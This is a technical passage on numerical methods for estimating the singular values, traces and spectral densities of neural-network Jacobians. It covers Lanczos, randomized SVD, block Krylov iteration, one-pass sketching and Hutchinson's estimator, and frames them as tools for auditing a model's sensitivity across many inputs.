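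The starting vector is an equal mix of the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are the singular vectors of J. Multiplying by JᵀJ scales the first component by 45 and the second by 5, so each step shrinks the second ninefold relative to the first. For any matrix, the slowest-shrinking unwanted component is multiplied by λ₂/λ₁ at each step, relative to the component being sought. The error in the estimate of λ₁ falls faster because it depends on the square of the unwanted component. In the example, the estimate of λ₁ = 45 is off by 20, then 0.49, then 0.006.

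If the two largest singular values are close, λ₂/λ₁ is near 1 and the unwanted part fades slowly. *Estimating the Largest Eigenvalue of a Positive Definite Matrix* (O'Leary, Stewart and Vandergraft, 1979) showed that the estimated value is still often good after very few steps, even for large matrices. The parts that fade slowly belong to directions with nearly the same gain as the top one, so they hardly change the estimate.

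### The Lanczos method

The Lanczos method, which Cornelius Lanczos developed in the late 1940s, uses all the vectors that power iteration computes, rather than only the latest. The vectors v, Av, A²v and so on, where A = JᵀJ and v is the starting vector, span a Krylov subspace. The method finds the largest factor by which J stretches any vector in this subspace. Power iteration's current vector lies in the same subspace, so with the same starting vector and number of products, the Lanczos estimate is at least as good in exact arithmetic.

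To search the subspace, the method builds a basis q₁, q₂, … of perpendicular vectors of length 1. At each step, it multiplies the latest basis vector by A, subtracts the parts that lie along earlier basis vectors, and scales the remainder to length 1. Because A is symmetric, only the two latest vectors have parts to subtract, which gives the three-term recurrence

A qₙ = βₙ₋₁ qₙ₋₁ + αₙ qₙ + βₙ qₙ₊₁.

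Here αₙ is the component of A qₙ along qₙ, and βₙ is the length of the remainder. The method builds a small k × k tridiagonal matrix T, with the α's on the diagonal, the β's just above and below it, and zeros elsewhere. An ordinary eigenvalue routine computes the eigenvalues of T almost instantly. These eigenvalues, known as Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of A.

For example, let J be diagonal with singular values 3, 2 and 1, so that A has eigenvalues 9, 4 and 1, and start from a vector with three equal entries. After two products,

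T = [[4.67, 3.30], [3.30, 5.64]],

whose eigenvalues are 8.49 and 1.82. They approximate the two ends of the spectrum, 9 and 1, and there is no approximation yet to the 4 in the middle. Power iteration estimates the largest eigenvalue as 8.10 after two products and 8.81 after three. The third product makes the Lanczos values exact, because the number of steps has reached the number of distinct eigenvalues.

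The Lanczos method finds the eigenvalues at the ends of the spectrum first because a polynomial of low degree can single them out. Every vector in the Krylov subspace is a polynomial in A applied to the starting vector, so the method in effect searches for a polynomial that is large at λ₁ and small at the other eigenvalues. Power iteration is limited to a plain power such as x¹⁰, while the Lanczos method can do about as well as the Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and grow very quickly outside it. At x = 1.1, x¹⁰ is 2.6 and the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 is 42. If we shift and stretch the interval to cover the unwanted eigenvalues, such a polynomial is much larger at an eigenvalue just beyond the end than at the unwanted ones. Singling out an eigenvalue in the middle, with unwanted neighbors on both sides, takes a much higher degree.

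Parlett, Simon and Stringer (1982), in *On estimating the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm*, found the method especially efficient for large matrices when low accuracy is enough. Low accuracy is enough for a first pass over a dataset, since an auditor looking for a singular value several times the usual size does not need four correct digits.

### Golub-Kahan bidiagonalization

Working with JᵀJ squares the singular values, which can make small ones impossible to distinguish from rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, each rounding introduces a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a singular value is 10,000 times smaller than the largest, its square is 100 million times smaller than the largest square, which is below that error.

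Golub-Kahan bidiagonalization avoids the squaring. It uses the same products as the Lanczos method but builds separate bases for the inputs, v₁, v₂, …, and the outputs, u₁, u₂, …:

- J vₙ = βₙ₋₁ uₙ₋₁ + αₙ uₙ
- Jᵀuₙ = αₙ vₙ + βₙ vₙ₊₁

On the two-by-two example with v₁ = (1, 0), the first product is (3, 4), so α₁ = 5 and u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). Next, Jᵀu₁ = (5, 4). Subtracting 5v₁ leaves (0, 4), so β₁ = 4 and v₂ = (0, 1). Finally, Jv₂ = (0, 5), and subtracting 4u₁ leaves (−2.4, 1.8), which has length 3, so α₂ = 3. The α's form the diagonal of a small matrix B and the β's go just above it:

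B = [[5, 4], [0, 3]].

The singular values of B are 6.71 and 2.24, the same as those of J. For a large Jacobian, we stop after k steps and use the singular values of the k × k matrix B as estimates. In exact arithmetic, BᵀB equals the Lanczos matrix T, so both methods give the same estimate of the largest singular value after the same number of steps.

The Arnoldi method is the counterpart of Lanczos for finding eigenvalues of a square matrix that isn't symmetric, such as a layer-to-layer Jacobian. It has to subtract each new vector's components along all earlier basis vectors.

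### How many steps are enough

An auditor does not know in advance whether a Jacobian's top singular values are close together, so guarantees that hold in either case are the most useful. Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved such guarantees in 1992 for a random starting vector. To reach a relative error of e in λ₁, power iteration needs log(n)/e steps on average and the Lanczos method needs log(n)/√e, up to constant factors, where n is the number of inputs and log is the natural logarithm. For n = 4,096 and an error of 1%, that is about 830 steps for power iteration and 83 for Lanczos. A 1% error in λ₁ is about a 0.5% error in the singular value.

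Tropp (2021), in *Randomized block Krylov methods for approximating extreme eigenvalues*, gives bounds with explicit constants. With one starting vector, the average error of the Lanczos method is at most e once the number of steps reaches

(2.70 + log 8n)/(4√e) − 1/2,

which comes to 33 steps in the same case. Fewer are enough if the eigenvalues fall off quickly. If they are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, another form of the bound gives 14 steps.

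A gap between the top two eigenvalues helps both methods. Power iteration's unwanted parts then shrink by at least a fixed factor per step. For the Lanczos method, let γ be the gap λ₁ − λ₂ divided by the distance from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Tropp's bound for this case is

(log 4n + 2 log(1/e) + log 2π)/(4√γ).

The error now appears only inside a logarithm, so extra digits take few extra steps. The table applies these formulas to n = 4,096.

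| Relative error in λ₁ | Power iteration, log(n)/e | Lanczos, log(n)/√e | Lanczos, Tropp's bound without a gap | Lanczos, Tropp's bound with a 10% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 832 | 832 ÷ 10 ≈ 83 | 33 | 17 |
| 0.01% | 83,178 | 832 | 327 | 24 |

If λ₂ is 10% below λ₁, each step of power iteration eventually multiplies the error in the estimate of λ₁ by 0.9², or 0.81. In Tropp's experiments with the Lanczos method on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with such a gap, the error in most runs changed little for about five steps, then fell by a factor of roughly four per step.

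These bounds concern the average error, but an auditor who processes many inputs also has to consider the worst runs. For n = 4,096, Tropp's bound on the chance that the error exceeds 1% after q steps is 256 × exp(−(2q + 1)/10). This is 32% after 33 steps, about 1% after 50, and just under one in a million after 97. Actual failure rates may be much lower, since these are upper limits for any matrix of that size. In exact arithmetic, both methods can only underestimate the largest singular value, so stopping early can hide an input with an unusually large value but can't make an ordinary input look extreme.

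### Why the start is random

If the starting vector has no component along the top singular vector, as with (1, −1) in the two-by-two example, repeatedly multiplying by JᵀJ will not create one. Epperly and colleagues note that, after decades of searching, no known deterministic algorithm is nearly as fast as power iteration with a random start.

A random vector almost certainly has a component along the top singular vector, usually a small one. In 4,096 dimensions, the square of that component averages 1/4,096 of the vector's squared length. Repeated multiplication amplifies it exponentially relative to components with clearly smaller singular values, so the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. Kireeva and Tropp (2024), in *Randomized matrix computations*, point out that power iteration reaches any desired accuracy with probability one, but after a random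 number of steps.

The distribution of the starting vector also matters. Tropp shows that choosing its direction uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst orientation of a matrix with given eigenvalues. Drawing each entry from the same Gaussian distribution produces such a direction. Starting with several random vectors at once, as the block methods in the next section do, gives further protection.

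### Rounding errors and ghost eigenvalues

The Lanczos recurrence saves work by orthogonalizing each new vector against only the latest two, since in exact arithmetic it is already perpendicular to the rest. Rounding leaves the vectors slightly off perpendicular, and the errors grow. In an example from Chen's *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024), the three largest eigenvalues of the matrix are 1000.00, 588.17 and 345.97. Without a correction, the five largest eigenvalues of the computed T are 1000.00 three times and 588.17 twice.

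Specialists call the repeats ghost eigenvalues. They appear because the basis vectors lose orthogonality as a Ritz value converges, as Chris Paige showed in the 1970s. The method then finds the same direction again and returns a duplicate eigenvalue. Ghosts have little effect on an audit that uses only the largest singular value, since the copies agree with the original. But they would add duplicates to a list of the ten largest and distort any stable rank or effective rank computed from it.

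The usual remedy is reorthogonalization, which subtracts from each new vector its components along all earlier basis vectors, so all of them must be stored. For a text of 1,000 tokens in a model of width 4,096, each vector has about 4.1 million entries and takes 16 megabytes in 32-bit precision, so 33 of them need about 540 megabytes and 1,000 need 16 gigabytes. Krämer and colleagues, who developed software for using the Lanczos and Arnoldi methods on matrices as large as neural network Jacobians, assume that the whole basis fits in memory. Reorthogonalization adds little arithmetic, about 9 billion operations over 33 steps, compared with roughly 16 trillion to evaluate an 8-billion-parameter model once on the same text. Selective and partial reorthogonalization reduce this work, and some uses of the Lanczos method, such as estimating a spectral density, often work without reorthogonalization.

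Low-precision arithmetic is a more serious limit for large models. Many run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, in which a single rounding can cause a relative error of up to 0.4%. These errors arise throughout the forward and backward passes, so the computed products Jv and Jᵀu are inexact. Adding a matrix E to J can change J's singular values by as much as the largest singular value of E. If rounding effectively changes J by 1% of its largest singular value, the auditor can't count on estimating that value to better than 1%, however many steps the method takes.

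According to Chen's summary of the theory, rounding errors in the recurrence grow with the machine precision multiplied by a polynomial in the number of steps. The results require the precision to be fine enough for the number of steps, and it is doubtful that bfloat16 is fine enough for dozens of steps. Keeping the basis vectors and their inner products in 32-bit precision is a safeguard that adds little overhead, but it doesn't remove the errors that arise inside the model. Running the model itself in 32 bits reduces those errors but doubles the memory needed for the weights.

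In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) used the Lanczos method on a matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights of a small network. The network had only 2,701 weights, so they could also build the matrix explicitly and compare the matrix-free products with the explicit ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, the entries generally differed by about 10⁻⁸, which indicates the accuracy possible in a favorable case. For a large model, an auditor can test the products without building the matrix by comparing uᵀ(Jv) with (Jᵀu)ᵀv for random vectors u and v. The two numbers should be equal, and their difference gives a rough idea of the rounding error.

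### Checking a result

An estimate can stop changing before it is accurate, so the residual is a better check. If θ is the estimate of an eigenvalue of A and v is the corresponding vector of length 1, the residual is Av − θv. When A is symmetric, some eigenvalue of A must lie within the residual's length of θ. In the Lanczos method, finding this length takes almost no extra computation, because it equals the latest β multiplied by the absolute value of the last entry in the eigenvector of T that belongs to θ. An auditor who suspects rounding errors can compute the residual directly with one more pair of products.

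In the example with eigenvalues 9, 4 and 1, the estimate θ after two steps is 8.49 and the residual has length 1.61, so an eigenvalue must lie between 6.88 and 10.10. This kind of interval is often too wide, and here the actual error is only 0.51. Dividing the squared residual length by the distance from θ to the nearest other eigenvalue gives a tighter bound, here 2.58/4.49 = 0.57, but the auditor needs to know roughly where the other eigenvalues are to use it.

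A small residual proves that θ is near an eigenvalue, but that eigenvalue need not be the largest. The starting vector (1, −1) has a residual of exactly zero and still gives the wrong singular value. Random starts can fail in a less extreme way, known as misconvergence. In Tropp's experiments, some runs settled on the second-largest eigenvalue for many steps before finding the largest. If the top two eigenvalues differ by 10%, a run stopped during those steps underestimates λ₁ by 10% while appearing to have converged. Repeating the calculation from a new random start reduces the chance of missing this error.

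An accurate estimate of the largest singular value can come with an inaccurate singular vector. Suppose the top two singular values are 1 and 0.999. Any mixture of their input directions has a gain between those two numbers, so the estimated value is within 0.1% of the true one. Power iteration would need about 350 steps to halve the vector's component along the second direction relative to its component along the first. Del Corso (1995), in *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start*, proved that power iteration has no guarantee for the vector that is independent of the gap between the top two values. For any fixed number of steps, there is a matrix for which a typical random start gives a vector almost perpendicular to the right one. Leyk and Woźniakowski (1998), in *Estimating a largest eigenvector by Lanczos and polynomial algorithms*, proved that the Lanczos method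 has no such guarantee either.

An accurate estimate of the largest eigenvalue limits where the estimated vector can be. If λ₁ is 1 and the estimate is 0.99, a formula from Tropp implies that at least 90% of the vector's squared length lies in directions whose eigenvalues exceed 0.9. An auditor can therefore compare sensitive directions across inputs more reliably by using the whole span of directions with nearly equal singular values. If the auditor compares only the top vectors, two runs on the same input could return quite different ones, and the auditor might mistake the difference for a change in the model's behavior.

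## Randomized singular value decomposition and block methods

Randomized singular value decomposition estimates the k largest singular values of a Jacobian J and their singular vectors from a block of random probe vectors. Block methods like this one multiply J by many vectors at once, which suits the hardware that runs neural networks, whereas single-vector Lanczos must finish each product before starting the next. They also return a subspace of sensitive directions, which an auditor can compare across inputs more reliably than single vectors.

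### The algorithm

Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, set out the standard form of the method. For a Jacobian with m rows and n columns, the steps are:

1. Choose k and a small surplus p, known as the oversampling parameter. Fill a test matrix Ω, which has n rows and k + p columns, with independent Gaussian random numbers.
2. Multiply J by each column of Ω to get Y = JΩ. This takes k + p Jacobian-vector products.
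3. Find k + p perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the columns of Y, and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
4. Compute B = QᵀJ, which takes one vector-Jacobian product for each column of Q.
5. Compute the singular values of B with an ordinary routine, which is fast because B has only k + p rows. The k largest are the estimates for J.

A random vector contains every input direction in roughly equal amounts. J stretches each direction by its own singular value, so the columns of Y lean toward the output directions with the largest singular values. Suppose J is diagonal with singular values 3, 2 and 1, and the columns of Ω are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0), which keep the arithmetic simple. The columns of Y are then (3, 2, 1) and (3, −2, 0), and steps 3 and 4 give

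B = [[2.41, 1.07, 0.27], [1.73, −1.62, −0.11]].

The singular values of B are 2.97 and 1.95, close to the true values of 3 and 2. In exact arithmetic, the estimates can't exceed the true values, because multiplying by Qᵀ can only discard part of J's output.

A block of exactly k random vectors can have almost no component along some mixture of the k leading directions. Oversampling, which adds a small number p of extra vectors, makes this very unlikely. Halko and colleagues recommend p = 5 or p = 10 and see little reason to go beyond p = k. In one of their bounds, the chance of an unusually large error is at most 6/pᵖ, which is 0.2% for p = 5 and less than one in a billion for p = 10.

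When J has thousands of small singular values, their combined contribution to Y can outweigh that of the leading ones, even with oversampling. A variant called block power iteration, or randomized subspace iteration, reduces their share by multiplying Y by Jᵀ and then by J, q times, before step 3. Y becomes (JJᵀ)^q JΩ, in which each singular value appears to the power 2q + 1. With q = 2, a direction with twice the gain of another gets 32 times its weight. In the three-by-three example, a single repetition improves the estimates to 2.9995 and 1.997.

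Each power iteration adds 2(k + p) products, so the total with q iterations is (2q + 2)(k + p). For k = 20 and p = 10, that is 60 products without power iterations and 180 with two. According to Halko and colleagues, one or two iterations are usually enough.

Repeated multiplication also pulls all the columns of Y toward the same few directions, and rounding errors then erase information about the other directions. In 32-bit arithmetic with q = 2, the calculation would lose singular values below about 4% of the largest. Recomputing an orthogonal basis for the columns after every multiplication by J or Jᵀ prevents this with little extra computation.

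### The error bound and a flat spectrum

The usual measure of error is the largest singular value of J − QQᵀJ, the part of J that Q misses. Even the best k directions leave an error of σₖ₊₁, the first singular value after the top k. Halko and colleagues proved that without power iterations the average error is at most

(1 + √(k/(p − 1))) σₖ₊₁ + (2.718 √(k + p)/p) √(σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …).

The last square root includes every singular value after the first k, so the bound can be large if there are many of these values, even if each one is small.

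In one hard case, k = 20, p = 10, n = 4,096, and every singular value after the twentieth equals 1. The best possible error is 1. The bound's first term is 2.49 and its second is 1.489 × √4,076 = 95.05, which total about 97.5. The error cannot exceed J's largest singular value, so the bound is useless unless that value is larger than 97.5.

Transformers can produce spectra of this kind. The block of a layer's Jacobian that links a position to itself is the identity matrix plus a correction. If the correction has rank r, at most 2r of the block's singular values differ from 1.

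With q power iterations, the new bound is the (2q + 1)th root of the original bound computed with the singular values raised to the power 2q + 1. In the flat case, raising singular values of 1 to a power leaves them unchanged, so the new bound is the (2q + 1)th root of 97.5.

| Power iterations q | Products, (2q + 2) × 30 | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 97.5 |
| 1 | 120 | 4.6 |
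| 2 | 180 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 240 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 360 | 1.5 |

Using the extra products for more vectors helps much less than using them for power iterations. A block of 90 vectors without power iterations also takes 180 products, and its bound is 25. Neither change is needed when the spectrum is steep. For example, if each singular value after the twenty-first is half the one before, the bound with 60 products is 4.2.

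The number of passes through the model must therefore depend on how fast the spectrum falls, which an auditor may not know in advance. The product of all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B has a very low effective rank, so it should be much easier to handle than the last layer alone. The mean Jacobian of GPT-2 medium, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has nearly full rank, so its spectrum may well have a long tail too.

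The bounds in the table are for the average error over the random choice of Ω. Halko and colleagues also bound the probability of a large error. In the flat case with two power iterations, the chance of an error above 3.1 is less than 0.03%. Over a million inputs, that allows up to about 270 such runs, although the true number may be far smaller.

An auditor can convert the error into an interval for each singular value. If s is the estimated singular value, σ is the true one and E is the error, then s² ≤ σ² ≤ s² + E². With s = 10 and E = 2.5, σ lies between 10 and 10.31, which is accurate enough to flag an outlier. With s = 10 and E = 97.5, the upper limit is 98.

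### Block Krylov iteration

Block power iteration computes a sequence of blocks, JΩ, (JJᵀ)JΩ, (JJᵀ)²JΩ and so on, and uses only the last one. Randomized block Krylov iteration keeps all the blocks, builds a single orthogonal basis for all their columns, and then continues with step 4 of the algorithm. It improves on block power iteration for the same reason the Lanczos method improves on power iteration, which is that it can combine the blocks into a polynomial in JJᵀ that is much more selective than a single power.

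*Does block size matter in randomized block Krylov low-rank approximation?* (Chen, Epperly and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for starting blocks of any size from 1 to k. Block Krylov iteration finds a rank-k approximation whose error is at most 1 + e times the best possible, after about k/√e matrix-vector products, up to logarithmic factors. It also estimates each of the top k squared singular values to within e times σ²ₖ₊₁. Block power iteration needs about k/e products for similar accuracy. For an error within 1% of the best, e is 0.01, so 1/√e is 10 and 1/e is 100. In the flat-tail example, bringing the bound for block power iteration down to 1.01 would take about 230 power iterations.

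The guarantee holds with 99% probability, which would be too low for an audit of a million inputs. But the number of products grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability, so a much stricter requirement adds relatively little work.

Before this proof, the best bound on the number of products needed with a block of b vectors was proportional to b(k − b + 1). For k = 200 and b = 20, that is 18 times as many products as the new result. The old bound conflicted with practice, where blocks of intermediate size are often fastest.

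Small blocks usually need fewer products in total. With 200 multiplications by JJᵀ, a single starting vector allows polynomials of degree 200, while a block of 20 vectors allows only degree 10. But large blocks make each product faster, because a processor can multiply a matrix by many vectors at once, reading the matrix from memory once instead of once per vector. On a laptop, Chen and colleagues multiplied a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix by 200 vectors nine times faster as a block than one by one. In their test of a rank-200 approximation, a block size of 20 took the least time, although smaller blocks needed fewer products. Epperly and colleagues suggest a default block size between 10 and 100 when k is large enough.

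For a neural network, a block method sends b vectors through each layer's derivatives together, so the accelerator reads the layer's weights once for all of them. This probably helps less with long texts, because a single product for a 1,000-token text already gives the accelerator a thousand positions to process at once. Each extra vector also needs memory, and block Krylov iteration has to keep all its blocks. For a 1,000-token text, 200 basis vectors with a width of 4,096 per token would take 3.3 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

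Blocks have another advantage when singular values repeat. If J has two singular values of exactly 5, the single-vector Lanczos method finds only one of them in exact arithmetic, since its Krylov subspace contains only one direction for each distinct value. A block of two vectors can find both, which matters for any summary that counts singular values and helps distinguish real repeats from the ghost eigenvalues that rounding creates. Epperly and colleagues describe an alternative, adding a tiny random diagonal matrix to JJᵀ or JᵀJ to separate the repeated values enough for the single-vector method to find them.

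### Measured costs on neural networks

Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks*, timed three ways of finding the leading right singular vectors of a small network's Jacobian. They took the Jacobian with respect to the weights because they wanted to correct the trained network's remaining errors. The network had four hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and the Jacobian covered only 2,000 training points, so they could build the full matrix.

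| Method, for 400 singular vectors | Time |
|---|---|
| Full Jacobian and exact decomposition | 16.37 s |
| Block power iteration, 20 iterations | 1.22 s |
| Randomized decomposition, p = 50, no power iterations | 0.18 s |

The corrected networks had nearly the same test error with all three methods. The singular vectors also agreed closely, apart from small differences among the less dominant ones. Twenty iterations on a block of 400 vectors take about 16,000 products, compared with 900 for the randomized method, which explains most of the difference between the last two rows. The randomized method probably also benefited from the spectrum. Cao and Zhang report that the problem became severely ill-conditioned as they included more directions, which suggests that the singular values fall off steeply. An auditor can't assume the same speedup for a flat spectrum, because the randomized method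 would then need power iterations too.

In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (ICML 2026 workshop), Ayyub and Strand applied block power iteration to a much larger model, Qwen3-14B. They recovered the top k right singular vectors of a layer-to-layer Jacobian in roughly 15 forward passes per pair of layers, which was fast enough to cover every pair in the model. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and therefore 780 pairs, so covering them all takes about 11,700 passes for one prompt, and an auditor with a million prompts would have to limit the analysis to a few pairs.

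Jacobian-vector products can be approximated without forward-mode differentiation, which some software doesn't support. *JIVE* (2026), a method for making the samples of generative models more varied, approximates Jw by [F(x + εw) − F(x)]/ε for small ε. This takes two ordinary evaluations of the model F, and F(x) can be reused for every w. ε must be small enough to limit the error from the curvature of F, but not so small that rounding can distort or erase the difference, especially in 16-bit arithmetic. JIVE also has a version that stops block power iteration after one round, which is reasonable when a rough set of strong directions is enough.

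### One pass over a dataset

Randomized decomposition also works on the mean Jacobian of a dataset, since multiplying the mean by a vector only requires averaging the products Jᵢv over the inputs. But step 4 needs Q, which is unknown until step 2 has covered every input. The basic method therefore takes two passes through the dataset, and two power iterations raise this to six. Each pass runs the model on every input, so the auditor gets only one pass if a service deletes its users' texts after answering them.

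A one-pass method collects everything it needs the first time. The auditor draws two random matrices, Ω and Ψ, before starting. For each input, the auditor computes JᵢΩ and JᵢᵀΨ, adds them to two running averages Y and W, and discards them. At the end, the approximation of the mean Jacobian is

Y (ΨᵀY)⁺ Wᵀ,

where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that are not square or not invertible. This is the generalized Nyström approximation. Epperly and colleagues recommend giving Ψ 1.5 to 2 times as many columns as Ω. With 100 and 200 columns and a 4,096 × 4,096 Jacobian, each input takes 300 products instead of the 4,096 needed to compute its Jacobian exactly. The two running averages, or sketches, together take up about 5 megabytes, however many inputs the dataset has.

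Approximating the sensitivity matrix M, the average of JᵢᵀJᵢ, takes only one random matrix Ω because M is symmetric. The auditor averages Jᵢᵀ(JᵢΩ) to get Y = MΩ, and the approximation is Y(ΩᵀY)⁺Yᵀ. In exact arithmetic, it never overestimates an eigenvalue of M. Suppose M is [[25, 20], [20, 25]], with eigenvalues 45 and 5, and Ω is the single column (1, 0). Then Y is (25, 20) and ΩᵀY is 25, so the approximation is YYᵀ/25. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is (25² + 20²)/25 = 41, which is closer to 45 than the estimate of 25 from the first step of power iteration with the same Ω.

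An auditor can save some work by sketching the mean Jacobian and the sensitivity matrix together, because both calculations can use the same products JᵢΩ. Averaging hides rare inputs in both sketches, just as it does in the exact averages. But each JᵢΩ is briefly in memory, so the auditor can record its size for that input before adding it to the total.

One pass is also less accurate than two. Halko and colleagues warn that the equations for the final approximation are often ill-conditioned, which can magnify the error considerably, and they recommend using extra columns to limit it. A flat spectrum increases the error further, and ordinary power iterations can't be used to reduce it because they require more passes.

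In *Improving Sketching Algorithms for Low-Rank Matrix Approximation via Sketch-Power Iterations*, Chang and Yang (2026) propose a partial substitute for power iterations. During the same pass, their method collects another sketch Z = AΦ of the matrix A, where Φ is a random matrix with more columns than Ω. It then replaces Y with (ZZᵀ)^q Y. Because Φ is random, ZZᵀ is on average proportional to AAᵀ, so multiplying by it approximates a power iteration without reading the data again. In their experiments with a fixed amount of storage, one or two such iterations substantially improved accuracy, and one was enough to approximate the leading singular vectors well on real data with a flat spectrum. In a Jacobian audit, the larger sketch would require more Jacobian products for every input.

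A sample of the dataset may be enough to find the common directions, but not those specific to rare inputs. Cao and Zhang found a stable set of r directions from batches of data with only about r + 1,000 outputs in total.

### Estimating the error afterward

The theoretical bounds depend on singular values that the auditor doesn't know, but a few extra products can estimate the actual error. The auditor draws r new Gaussian vectors ω, computes Jω for each, and subtracts the part that Q already covers to get Jω − QQᵀJω. Halko and colleagues show that the error is at most 7.98 times the length of the longest of these r differences, except with probability 10⁻ʳ. With five vectors, the failure probability is one in 100,000, so the bound could fail for about ten inputs in a million.

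This check is very loose for a flat spectrum, because the length of each leftover vector reflects the Frobenius norm of the part Q misses, while the error is only that part's largest singular value. If Q misses about 4,000 directions, each with a singular value of 1, each leftover vector has a length of about 63, so the check gives an upper limit of roughly 500 for a true error of 1.

Applying power iteration or the Lanczos method to J − QQᵀJ gives a tighter estimate. Each product with this matrix takes one product with J and a little arithmetic with Q. Epperly and colleagues explain that in the worst case any method needs a number of products proportional to log n to estimate a largest singular value even within a constant factor, so this check unavoidably takes more products than estimating a Frobenius norm. For n = 4,096, log n is only about 8. The result is an estimate from below, so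 the auditor needs to add some margin before using it as E in the interval for σ.

In a one-pass calculation, the auditor can set aside a few extra probe vectors ω at the start and average their products Jᵢω along with the rest. The auditor can then estimate the Frobenius error without another pass by multiplying the finished approximation by the same vectors and comparing the results with these averages.

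Error estimates also let the auditor choose the number of columns separately for each input. Halko and colleagues suggest starting with 32 random vectors and doubling the total until the estimated error falls below a chosen tolerance. The smallest rank that can achieve this equals the number of singular values above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 3, for example, it is the number of independent directions in which the model amplifies a small change more than threefold. The auditor can estimate this number by counting the computed singular values above the tolerance, then compare it across inputs.

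## Estimating traces and spectral densities from random probes

The sum of squared singular values and the spectral density depend on every singular value of the Jacobian J, so the few largest aren't enough to compute them. Random probes can estimate both without finding each singular value. A single Jacobian product gives a rough estimate of the sum, and a few hundred usually give a rough estimate of the density. Both estimates are least reliable when a single direction matters most, which is a serious limitation in a search for anomalies.

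### Hutchinson's estimator

The sum of J's squared singular values is the trace of JJᵀ, which equals both the sum of that matrix's eigenvalues and the sum of its diagonal entries.

Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace of any square matrix A that we can multiply by vectors. The estimate is vᵀAv, where v is a random probe vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. This product is the sum of Aᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all i and j. Since vᵢvⱼ averages 0 when i and j differ, and vᵢ² averages 1, the average of vᵀAv is the sum of A's diagonal entries, which is its trace.

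For A = JJᵀ, vᵀAv is the squared length of Jᵀv. The auditor therefore estimates the trace of A by drawing m random probes v, computing Jᵀv for each with one vector-Jacobian product, and averaging the squared lengths. In the two-by-two example, J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]], the trace is the sum of the squared singular values, which is 50. Suppose each entry of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The probe (1, 1) gives Jᵀv = (7, 5), with squared length 74, and (1, −1) gives (−1, −5), with squared length 26. The other two possible probes are the negatives of these and give the same squared lengths, so the average over all four is exactly 50.

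Jacobian-vector products work too, because JᵀJ has the same trace. Here the squared lengths of Jv are 90 and 10, which also average 50 but lie further apart. Averaging the square of each entry of Jv over the probes also estimates the squared length of the corresponding row of J, which measures how strongly that output responds to the input. For the same two probes, Jv is (3, 9) and (3, −1), so the averages are 9 and 41, the exact values for the two rows. Epperly and colleagues point out that the relative standard error for each row is at most √(2/m), however large the other rows are. An auditor can therefore see which outputs or token positions account for a large trace.

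The estimator is named after Michael Hutchinson, who described it in 1989, though Didier Girard had proposed it two years earlier and physicists used similar methods in the 1970s. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) uses it to train an image generator against a critic, a network that gives each image many scores. The training penalizes the sum of squared singular values of the critic's Jacobian. Computing this sum exactly would take one backward pass per score, so the method estimates it with a single random-sign probe per image. The noise averages out over the images in each batch, but it would not for an auditor who needs a separate estimate for each input.

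### How noisy the estimate is

For Gaussian probes, the error has a simple formula. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values of J, and let g₁, g₂ and so on be the components of v along the corresponding output directions. A Gaussian vector has the same distribution after any rotation, so these components are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, and

‖Jᵀv‖² = σ₁²g₁² + σ₂²g₂² + …

Each gᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared length therefore has mean σ₁² + σ₂² + … and variance 2(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …). Averaging over m probes divides the variance by m. The standard deviation divided by the mean is then

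relative standard error = √(2/(m r)), where r = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …).

Here r, called the participation ratio, is a rough count of the directions that contribute to the sum. It is 50 if J has 50 equal singular values and the rest are zero, and 1 if only one is nonzero. It is never below the stable rank. With m = 8 probes, the relative standard error is √(2/400), or about 7%, for r = 50, and √(2/8), or 50%, for r = 1. The estimate is noisiest when one direction dominates, because it then depends almost entirely on how much of that direction each probe contains.

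The errors at r = 1 are also lopsided. With eight probes, the estimate falls below half the true value about 14% of the time and exceeds twice the true value about 4% of the time. If a million inputs had the same sum and r = 1, about 42,000 of the estimates would be more than double that sum. With 50 equal singular values, the chance of an estimate that high is less than one in 10¹⁴. An auditor who flags inputs with large estimates should recompute those estimates with fresh probes, since many could be large by chance.

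Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many probes. For r = 1, a standard error of 1% would take 20,000 products, while 4,096 are enough to compute a full 4,096 × 4,096 Jacobian. Very rough estimates take few products, though. According to Epperly and colleagues, one Gaussian probe gives the Frobenius norm of any matrix to within a factor of ten with a probability of at least 92%. This rises to at least 99% with two probes and 99.9% with three.

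The auditor can estimate r from the same kind of probe. If K = JᵀJ, the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values is the trace of K², and the average squared length of Kv estimates it. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses one product Kv per probe to estimate both traces and takes their ratio as an effective rank. In the two-by-two example, Kv is (45, 45) for the probe (1, 1) and (5, −5) for (1, −1). Averaging over the two probes gives 50 for the trace of K and 2,050 for the trace of K², so r = 50²/2,050 = 1.22, between the stable rank of 1.11 and the ordinary rank of 2. But either probe alone would give r = 2, so a ratio from very few probes can be misleading.

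### Which probes to use

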